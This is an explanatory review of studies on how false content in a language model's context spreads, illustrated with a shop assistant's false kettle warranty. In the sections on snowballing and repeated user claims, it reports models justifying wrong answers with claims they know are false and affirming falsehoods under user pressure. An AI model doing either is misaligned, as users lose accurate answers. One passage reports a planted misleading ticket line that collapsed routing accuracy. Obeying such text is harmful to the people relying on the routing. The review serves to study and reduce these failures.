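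Demonstrations that all carry the same label reduce accuracy much more. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) asked six small models to classify descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after eight demonstrations. When all eight were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3 8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight were labeled "cat", but 0% when all eight were. In Llama 3.2 1B, the right answer could be read from the middle layers nearly every time, but later layers overrode it, much as Halawi and colleagues had found.

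These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Putting the prompt into a chat format reduced the loss to 18 points in one instruction-tuned model, though the benefit varied between model families. Teams that use a chat model should expect a weaker effect, but they still have a reason not to fill a prompt with demonstrations that all give the same answer.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026), which tests commercial models built to choose from a list of options. For each new item, software searched a pool of labelled examples for the 20 most similar and put up to three of them per label in the prompt. Bodner then made some of the labels in the pool wrong.

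Wrong labels hurt performance much more in this set-up than in the work of Min and colleagues. With 30% of the pool mislabelled at random, the main model, Jev, lost 3.9 points of accuracy. When the wrong labels were close in meaning to the right answer, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other models lost 12.6 on average. Four of the six did worse than with no examples. A chat model tested on one dataset was also vulnerable to wrong labels.

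Retrieval probably accounts for much of the difference. Min and colleagues picked demonstrations at random, so a wrong label usually belonged to a text unlike the one in question. Software that searches for similar texts finds the examples whose labels the model is most likely to copy. A search for "K200 warranty" finds the kettle answer with the false figure, while a random choice from 1,000 saved answers would rarely include it.

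Bodner also separated the harm a wrong label does by removing correct evidence from the harm it does by adding evidence for a wrong answer. On items that came with three correct examples, deleting examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less on average than giving them wrong labels, so it is safer to drop a doubtful example than to keep it. Giving all three examples the same wrong label lowered the score by 13.2 points more than giving them different wrong labels.

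The loss also grows faster with each wrong example. In another test, Jev started with three correct examples and was right about 92% of the time. Making one example wrong lowered its accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, making two wrong lowered it by 11.4, and making all three wrong lowered it by 38.2. Keeping one correct example therefore prevents much of the loss, which is a good argument for putting a line from the policy next to any saved answer that the assistant reads.

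Errors also did more harm where the model had been less confident. With 30% plausible errors in the pool, Jev lost 15.5 points on items where its top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 5.3 points on items where it was higher. None of these experiments used a private fact, such as the warranty period on one shop's kettle. A model that already knows what "refund" means can resist a mislabelled refund message, but it has no knowledge that contradicts a false warranty period unless the policy is in its context.

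Plausible wrong labels on 10% of the pool lowered Jev's accuracy by 1.8 points, but the examples still gave a net gain of 8.1 points, so discarding the whole pool would have done more harm than leaving the errors in. At 30%, the examples no longer gave a clear benefit. Checking a tenth of the pool recovered only about one point, so a light audit can't fix a badly contaminated pool.

A single false sentence can do more damage than a bad example if it directly concerns the question. Bodner added one line to support tickets saying that the wrong team should handle them, and routing accuracy fell from 87% to 33%. The line was written to mislead, so this is closer to an attack than to an ordinary error. But "the kettle is within its 36-month warranty" is the same kind of sentence, because it also states a conclusion about the matter the model has to decide.

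### One false claim leads to another

A model's answer becomes part of its own context as it writes, so an error in the first sentence can affect the second. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this with questions that early chat models could not answer in a single step. They wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number is prime (it always was)
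- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a series of flights connected two cities, given a list of 12 flights (none did)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasons. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. After a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

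Zhang and colleagues took the false claims out of these justifications and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had the knowledge to avoid these falsehoods but wrote them to fit an answer they had already given. Every claim in this test was false, though, so a model that tended to answer "No" would also have scored well.

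Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime-number questions, and at most 30% of the flight questions. Most current models approach hard questions this way, so the original failure is now much less common. However, a mistake in an early step could still carry over into later ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step and still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its errors involved snowballing.

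*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for the same effect in long factual answers. The study covers the open model families Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion), and Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion). Its prompts came from the FActScore biographies, LongFact++ (an expanded set of factual questions), and WildHallucinations (subjects that people had asked chatbots about). Claude split the answers into claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of pages for the third.

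The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim just before it was supported. It covers the four smallest Qwen3 models on LongFact++ and includes only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This restriction partly controls for subjects the model knows nothing about.

| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
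|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models were less likely to make a first fabrication, but that fabrication multiplied the risk of another by a larger factor. In percentage points, the risk rose by 6 for the smallest model and by 20 or 21 for each of the others. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the factor therefore grew mainly because first fabrications became less common.

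The paper's claim that bigger models are "less reliable" needs the same care, because on LongFact++ the largest Qwen3 model got worse faster than the smallest but was more accurate throughout. The share of unsupported claims in the largest model's answers rose from 11% at the start to roughly 28% by the end, a relative increase of 153%. The smallest model's share rose from about 63% to roughly 72%, a relative increase of 14%.

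Chakrabarti explains the pattern by comparing each model with a stronger one. For a possible next token x, let

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the probability from the model and q the probability from the stronger model. A positive δ means that the model is more confident in x than the stronger model is. Averaging over the tokens the model might write gives

mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

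The mean of δ measures how far the two models differ overall, and it is the only part of the formula that includes the model's own uncertainty. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls "risk", depends on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every candidate token, so a detector that has access to only the first model can't calculate it. When a Qwen3 model began an unsupported claim, both its uncertainty and the risk jumped. Half of the jump in uncertainty was gone within one token, but the risk took three to five tokens to fall by half, so the model's uncertainty was falling back while it was still likely to make an error.

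To test whether this risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti ran the stronger model alongside the weaker one and reduced the variance where the two diverged sharply, keeping the mean fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. These figures are an upper limit because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. A developer with a stronger model could also use it to write the answer instead. In a narrower test, changing only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. That test included only cases where the second claim had been unsupported, so almost any change to the sampling would have removed some of these claims.

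The follow-on errors were also harder to detect by resampling. Across the four Qwen3 models in the table, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in an answer. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore flag a smaller share of the follow-on claims, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

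Part of this drop may come from how the study adapted semantic entropy to single claims. It compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and recorded whether each answer supported it, contradicted it or did neither. If none of the 25 mentions an invented detail, they all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0. Bouchard and colleagues' recommended method would give such a claim a low confidence score, because none of the answers supports it. Chakrabarti did not test that method. The comparison also leaves out supported claims, so it doesn't show how much worse entropy became at telling true claims from false ones.

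These ratios may not hold for the commercial models of late 2026. The main results on relative risk cover models only up to 8 billion parameters. A smaller check, on 32 prompts and at lower temperatures, included the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and there the ratio stayed above 1 but did not rise steadily with size. Chakrabarti examined no answers from models with more than 32 billion parameters, and all the models answered from memory, in English, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. No human checked Claude's labels. Even so, the direction of the effect is a reason for a checker that finds one false claim in a saved note to examine the claims that follow more closely, whatever their entropy.

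### False claims that a user repeats

A false statement can also come from the user and stay in the conversation history. A customer might insist that the K200 has a 36-month warranty until the assistant agrees. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes a test, published in *Scientific Reports*, of seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer versions have since replaced all seven.

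*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that when researchers repeated false statements within a conversation, seven models affirmed them in 0.08% to 12.3% of responses. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All the models were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits Bodner's finding that wrong examples do the most harm when a model is unsure.

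The chance that a model affirms a false claim at least once grows with the length of the conversation. If a model affirmed a false claim in 12.3% of responses and each response were independent, it would have a 73% chance of doing so at least once in ten responses. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance would be under 1%. Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so software that saves a single turn from such a conversation could store either the acceptance or the rejection.

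The study also measured how models responded to increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 looked the most persuadable, but according to the University of Arizona this was mostly because its sarcastic replies were hard to interpret. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 always corrected their errors when given a second chance, so a model that gives way in a conversation may still be able to answer correctly.

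*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) found a similar inconsistency in five families of commercial models. The researchers had each model write false statements about films and books, judge those statements in a separate interaction, and then respond to a user who treated them as true. Some models labelled a statement false and then confirmed it when the user pushed. One of the researchers, writing in Stuff (2026), ranked Claude as the most resistant, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The test had no independent record of which statements were true, so some statements the models labelled false may have been true, and the user's push may have corrected the model.

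### Checking in a fresh context

A model that writes a false claim in one context will often reject it in another. In the original conversation, the model is continuing text that already contains the error, and contradicting it would be an unusual continuation. In a new session, the model doesn't have to stay consistent with that text. The software can also send a smaller question, such as whether 13 divides 9677, instead of the one that led to the error.

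Models may also treat text differently when it appears as their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from outside. The rate of such failures averaged 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, so the rate may be lower for current systems.

The wording of the new question also affects the answer. "How long is the warranty on the K200?" is neutral, while "The K200 has a 36-month warranty, doesn't it?" again pressures the model to agree.

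Reviewing work in a fresh session may not catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the session that had produced the work, and the difference was not significant. Planted errors may reduce the advantage of a fresh session, because the model did not write them to support an earlier answer. The study's records are also weak. Song dropped one run of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and could not verify the other reviews by the same model.

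Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, not from mixing models.

Even the newest models can review code poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of agent-written code, half of them wrong. Seven, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, accepted less of it but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When the reviewers saw a wrong and a correct version of the same work separately, they judged both correctly in only 4% to 19% of cases.

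A fresh context doesn't supply information the model lacks either. The checks by Zhang and colleagues worked because the models could do the division, had learned something about the senators, or were given the list of flights. A model that has no information about the K200's warranty can only guess in a new session, so the software should include the warranty line from the policy with the question.

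## Selecting model-written examples for reuse

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to answer questions in a consistent way and plans to put eight of its 1,000 saved answers into every prompt as demonstrations. If 12% of the saved answers are false, a random choice of eight has a 64% chance of including at least one false answer. A safer way to build the set has five steps:

1. Have the model answer a wide range of real questions and write out its reasoning.
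2. Check the final answers and the reasoning.
3. Select examples that differ from one another.
4. Test the set on questions that played no part in building it.
5. Record where each example came from.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from mathematics and general-knowledge tests, which have answer keys, whereas a shop has to check its examples against its own policies.

### Similar questions gather similar mistakes

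*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced handwritten demonstrations with ones the model wrote itself. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question so that GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning before answering. Each question, with GPT-3's reasoning and answer, became a demonstration. The researchers assumed they had no answer key to check the demonstrations against, so some were wrong.

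Without demonstrations, GPT-3 answered 128 of 600 arithmetic problems wrong. Researchers then gave it eight demonstrations per problem, taken from its own answers to other problems. GPT-3 still got 46.9% of the 128 wrong when they chose the most similar problems as demonstrations, compared with 25.8% when they chose at random. One problem asked how long a chef would take to cook the rest of some potatoes. In the similar demonstrations, GPT-3 had calculated the time for all the potatoes, and it made the same mistake on this problem.

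On two other sets of problems, where people had written the reasoning, similar demonstrations scored slightly higher than random ones (48.0% against 47.6%, and 39.7% against 36.2%). The danger comes from combining similar questions with unchecked answers. Bodner likewise found that mislabelled examples do a lot of harm when software retrieves them for their similarity.

GPT-3's mistakes were also unevenly spread. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight clusters by similarity, and in one cluster GPT-3 got 52.3% wrong, compared with 21.3% overall. Their method, Auto-CoT, takes one demonstration from each cluster. If every mistake were in the same cluster, at most one of the eight demonstrations could be wrong.

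Within each cluster, the software starts with the most typical question and takes the first example that meets simple rules. The question can have at most 60 tokens and the reasoning at most five steps. In most of the arithmetic tests, the final answer must also appear in the reasoning. On the 600 problems, these rules cut the average number of wrong demonstrations from 1.3 to 0.3 out of eight.

Auto-CoT matched or beat handwritten demonstrations on all ten tests, though the margin was often less than a point. Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong demonstrations in eight did little harm on the arithmetic problems. Even when half were wrong, accuracy did not fall significantly.

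Another of their experiments, like a shop that saves answers as it goes, gave GPT-3 questions in batches of 30 and used its unchecked answers to earlier batches as demonstrations for later ones. From the second batch onwards, accuracy was about as high as with handwritten demonstrations, so the errors did not build up. But GPT-3 could already solve 79% of these problems without help, whereas it would have had no information about the K200's warranty.

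For the shop, selecting for variety means taking one example about warranties, one about refunds, one about deliveries and so on. Eight answers about the K200 could all repeat the same false warranty period.

### Keeping answers on which the model agrees with itself

Li and Qiu (2023), in *MoT*, filtered a model's answers before reusing them. Their method, Memory-of-Thought, has ChatGPT answer each question several times and keeps one line of reasoning that leads to the most common answer. It then computes the entropy of the final answers:

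u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a, and u is the counting version of semantic entropy, except that the software compares only the final answers. An eight–two split gives a u of 0.50, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The software discards the example if u is above a chosen threshold.

When a new question arrives, the software divides the stored examples into four clusters and finds the ten questions in each that are most similar to the new one. ChatGPT then picks the most helpful of each ten. Relevance mattered as well as variety. On questions that required arithmetic over a passage, examples drawn at random from the store scored 57.5, no better than a fixed handwritten set (57.6), while the full method scored 65.7.

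The table shows average scores over ten tests of arithmetic, common sense, facts and logical inference. In every row, ChatGPT reasoned step by step.

| Demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Fixed handwritten set | 65.5 |
| Its own answers, filtered by entropy | 69.2 |
| Its own answers, filtered with an answer key | 71.3 |

Selecting examples by agreement between attempts gave nearly two-thirds as much improvement over handwritten examples as selecting them with an answer key. Without any filter, the method did slightly worse than handwritten examples on some tests.

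A stricter threshold makes the remaining examples more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Li and Qiu found that even with a random tenth of the examples, the method still beat both the handwritten set and no examples. But a strict filter removes the questions on which the model is unsure, rather than a random selection, so the shop could end up with many examples about opening hours and none about warranties for business customers. It should count the remaining examples on each topic before choosing a threshold.

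People can also correct uncertain answers instead of discarding them. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) used the same entropy score to send the most uncertain 40% of GPT-3's answers to human reviewers. The reviewers changed, added or deleted single reasoning steps, and GPT-3 then answered again. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. The reviewers corrected test answers, not stored examples, but correcting stored examples in the same way could keep difficult topics in the store.

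As in detection, entropy misses false answers that the model gives every time.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An answer key can also catch errors in model-written examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) describes two ways to use one. In "reinforced" in-context learning, the model attempts each question several times, and the software keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The paper uses the other method, which takes less computation. It gives the model the correct answer and asks for an explanation. A match with the answer key then reveals little about the explanation, because the model was given the answer.

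Reasoning can be false even when the answer is right. Suppose a customer bought a K200 kettle 13 months ago and the assistant writes: "The K200 has a 36-month warranty. 13 is less than 36, so the kettle is covered." The real warranty lasts 24 months, so the kettle is covered, and a shop that checks only the conclusion will accept the example. If the next customer bought the same kettle 30 months ago, a model that copies the reasoning will wrongly approve the claim.

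In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of examples that contain false reasoning steps. Their dataset, NoRa, has 26,391 questions about addition in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into sequences of actions, and family relationships. They inserted false steps into the examples without changing the questions or final answers. In a base-9 problem, for instance, they might add "5 + 9 = 14", although base 9 has no digit 9. The steps after a false one were correct and did not use it.

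The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with three demonstrations. "Few" means about two or three false steps per demonstration, and "many" means about four to seven.

| Task | No demonstrations | Correct reasoning | Few false steps | Many false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Commands, same length as examples | 8.8% | 32.7% | 29.1% | 22.7% |
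| Commands, longer than examples | 0.0% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relationships | 40.0% | 45.7% | 36.7% | 28.3% |

Demonstrations with many false steps led to worse results than no demonstrations on three of the five tasks. On family relationships, even a few false steps had this effect. True but irrelevant statements, such as a list of the Earth's oceans, did less harm on most tasks. They lowered base-9 accuracy to 32.1% on average.

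These results look much worse than Auto-CoT's, where half the demonstrations could be wrong without much effect. But every demonstration in NoRa contained false steps. GPT-3.5 also depended on the demonstrations to learn base-9 addition, whereas GPT-3 could already solve most of the Auto-CoT problems. A question about the shop's own warranty terms is closer to the base-9 case.

Zhou and colleagues also compared several repairs. The table gives average accuracy over three levels of false steps.

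| Repair | Base-9 addition | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 32.8% |
| Ask the model to correct its own answer | 14.8% | 24.6% |
| Take a vote over several answers | 18.5% | 42.5% |
| Add a correct demonstration | 33.2% | 41.1% |
| Rewrite the faulty demonstrations, then vote | 53.7% | 50.1% |

The method in the last row needs one demonstration with correct reasoning. The prompt shows it next to a faulty one, and the model rewrites the faulty reasoning to match the correct one. The software discards any rewrite that changes the final answer, puts the rest in the prompt with the correct demonstration, and takes a vote over several answers. Voting explains some of the improvement, but voting alone helped much less than the full method on base-9 addition.

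The method doesn't work with every model. On base-9 addition with a moderate number of false steps, it raised Gemini Pro's accuracy from 21% to 77% but left Llama 2 70B at 3%. Llama 2 scored only 5% with correct demonstrations, so it was probably too poor at the task to repair the reasoning. Since the software checks only the final answer of each rewrite, anyone using the method should check the reasoning again before saving the rewrite.

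An example's answer must also follow from its reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the final answers between otherwise correct demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 17.0%. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive in a similar test by Zhou and colleagues, where its accuracy on base-9 addition fell from 46.4% to 35.7%.

In the kettle example, the shop can check the warranty period and any dates with hard tests. A reviewer or judge model can then check whether the conclusion follows. This takes more work than checking the answer alone, but a set of eight demonstrations is small enough for a person to read in full.

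### Keeping an error as a warning

A wrong answer can be useful if the prompt identifies and explains the mistake. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) wrote demonstrations with four parts: a question, a solution labelled as wrong, an explanation of the error, and a correct solution. In one example, someone visits a bookstore every month from October 2009, and the question depends on the date of the fifth visit. The wrong solution puts that visit in March 2010, and the explanation corrects this to February.

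The tests covered four models and five reasoning tasks. Compared with demonstrations that contained only correct solutions, the new format raised accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. The largest gain was 8 points, for Gemini Pro on working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4o mini, which already did well on most of the tasks, gained less than 2 points on each.

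When Cui and colleagues removed the explanation but kept the label, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks. On two of them, it did slightly worse than when it was given no wrong solution.

Mistakes taken from model output may work better than handwritten ones as examples of what to avoid. On questions about a table of penguins, DeepSeek 67B scored 81.5% with correct solutions only, 82.9% with handwritten mistakes and 88.4% with mistakes taken from model output. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro also did better with model-made mistakes, while GPT-4o mini scored 99.3% in every condition. This comparison covers only one task, and people wrote the explanations.

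The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the mistakes themselves, because the new demonstrations were also longer and explained the task in more detail. The researchers did not test correct solutions with equally detailed explanations.

The shop could turn its false kettle answer into a warning: "Wrong: the K200 has a 36-month warranty. The assistant did not check the policy, which gives 24 months." It should store the false claim, the label and the correction as one record. If software splits the record into passages, a search could return the false claim alone.

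### Whether current models still need examples

Much of this research used models from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones often solve mathematics problems better without demonstrations. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that demonstrations helped strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, mainly with formatting their answers. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model marked a different number as final. Demonstrations raised scores by leading models to put the answer last. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, prompts without demonstrations did as well or better in most tests. Older and smaller models, including Llama 2 7B, still reasoned better with demonstrations.

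Similar problems may affect the results in *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 reportedly scored 48.8% on grade-school mathematics without an example, 49.1% with an example it had written earlier, and 57.9% when it wrote the example and solved the problem in the same response. The paper concludes that writing an example helps more than reading it later. But these scores are suspiciously low, since Cui and colleagues measured about 93% for GPT-4o mini on the same test. The gain may partly reflect differences in how the model formatted its answers or how much reasoning it wrote.

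Even correct demonstrations can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, giving them high-quality solutions to the most similar problems in a large collection. On competition mathematics, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The losses on graduate-level science questions were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three demonstrations. The models often treated the new problem as the demonstrated one and copied steps that did not apply.

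Wang and colleagues reduced this copying by having the model compare the two problems, write down which methods carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 34% without a demonstration to 48% with this procedure.

The benefits that Auto-CoT and Memory-of-Thought reported therefore probably don't carry over to current reasoning models on mathematics, but the risk from similar examples seems to persist. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) also reports that choosing examples by similarity fails for reasoning tasks when the prompt contains many examples.

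It is less clear whether NoRa's results still hold. Cheng and colleagues replaced half the text in demonstrations with "XXX" and found little harm in most tests, especially with the largest model. But a model can ignore "XXX" more easily than a false warranty period, which looks like useful information. In 2026 experiments more relevant to the shop, Bodner found that plausible errors in retrieved examples still mislead current models.

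The shop can avoid much of this risk by leaving facts that may change out of its demonstrations. An example chosen for its friendly tone can show the assistant looking up the policy, with a placeholder instead of a real warranty period. To teach the reasoning, it may be enough to tell the model to find the purchase date, look up the warranty period and add the two.

### Testing the set and recording its sources

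Before using the demonstrations, the shop should test them on questions that it did not use to write or select them. It should include a prompt with no demonstrations in the comparison, since that may work best. The other prompts could contain the selected set, a handwritten set or a short instruction. The shop should score factual accuracy separately from format and tone, so that improvements in presentation don't hide false statements.

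Some test questions should reveal whether the model is copying answers from the demonstrations. If a demonstration concerns a kettle bought 13 months ago, the test should include a kettle bought 30 months ago and a product with a different warranty. The shop can also remove one demonstration at a time to find any that cause particular errors. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because demonstrations that improved an older model's answers can make a newer model's answers worse.

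Each example also needs a record of the original question, the model that wrote the answer, the evidence used to check it, and any later edits. If the shop changes the K200's warranty, it can use these records to find every example that relied on the old policy. The record should also show which examples are rewrites of others, since an error in the original may remain in the rewrites.

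## Removing a model's earlier answers from its context

Developers choose which answers to use as demonstrations, but every answer in a conversation normally stays in the history unless they change what the software sends to the model. The table shows the options for a conversation in which the assistant has said that the K200 has a 36-month warranty:

| Option | What the model reads before its next answer | Does the 36-month figure stay? |
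|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | All messages from the customer and the assistant | Yes |
| Keep the last exchange | The latest question and answer, plus the new question | Only if that exchange contains it |
| Summarise the answers | The customer's messages and a short summary of each answer | Only if a summary contains it |
| Drop the answers | The customer's messages, with a placeholder for each answer | Only if the customer has repeated it |
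| Restart | One new message that sets out the request | Only if someone copies it across |

Every option except the first can also remove information needed for later replies. For example, if the customer writes "I'll take the second option" and the context no longer contains the list of options, the model can't reliably identify which one the customer means.

### Past mistakes and later steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's past mistakes affect its later work. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in it a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right nearly every time, but accuracy on single turns fell as the conversation went on.

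Accuracy could fall during a long conversation because of its length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length has an effect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the extra errors were new mistakes.

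Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history. But even these models got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Reasoning before each answer made a bigger difference than model size. When Qwen3 models trained to reason did so, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result.

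The researchers asked the model at each turn to verify its previous total and recalculate it if necessary, but this was not enough. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. With Gemma3 12B, the smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. But in this task, the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. In a support conversation, the purchase date may appear only in the first message, and a short window would drop it.

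Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) followed a similar pattern. These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a correction from outside the model. Qwen3 8B numbered a long series of records, one per turn. After about 100 records, Serval changed the number in one of the model's answers to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a program put the last correct number before each new message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two turns.

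The shop could do the same by having software copy "K200 warranty: 24 months" from the product database before each answer. The reminder should be short. In another of Serval's tests, giving the model a list of the records it had already seen, which it could use for a different part of the task, caused counting errors in all 20 runs.

### Early wrong turns

In a conversation, a model's first error is often a wrong guess about what the user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks included programming, database queries and mathematics. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

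The models often answered before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on those answers. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' results, but a model can recompute a wrong total from the numbers in its prompt, whereas it can easily mistake a wrong assumption for part of the request.

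Laban and Hayashi tried two repairs that repeat the user's information. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
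| One piece per turn, then all the pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The model's final message contains the same information in the second and last rows. The only difference is the conversation before it, which lowered the score by 18 points for GPT-4o mini and 14 for GPT-4o. Restating the request therefore helps, but starting a new conversation helps more.

### What real conversations need

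Splitting an instruction across several user messages favours removing the model's earlier answers, because the user's messages always contain everything the model needs. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.2 on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two collections of chat logs.

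From the second round on, each model answered every user message once with the full history and once with each of four reduced contexts. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-context answer with the full-history answer. One researcher reviewed 80 of GPT-5's quality verdicts and agreed with 74. The table shows how many of the four models did as well as they did with the full history, allowing for small losses.

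| Reduced context | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, answers dropped | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Current message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries and the last exchange used about an eighth as much context as the full history. The models often answered better with summaries than with the full history, partly because they repeated less of what they had already written. Dropping the earlier answers reduced quality modestly, and deleting everything reduced it substantially.

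About 36% of user messages made sense on their own. Another 31% gave specific feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", which a model can often follow from the user's messages alone. The remaining third referred to earlier turns without such detail, as in "Reflect on your response".

The histories in this test contained answers from whichever model the user had originally talked to. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own earlier answers instead, removing them improved results for the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS. Qwen3 4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history.

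The researchers also looked for context pollution, where errors or habits in earlier answers carry over into later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 729 answers from GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind, with 39 cases, the model followed an earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction. Another 30 cases involved unsuitable code. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting that suited only the first method. Only 27 answers, under 4% of the total, carried over false facts.

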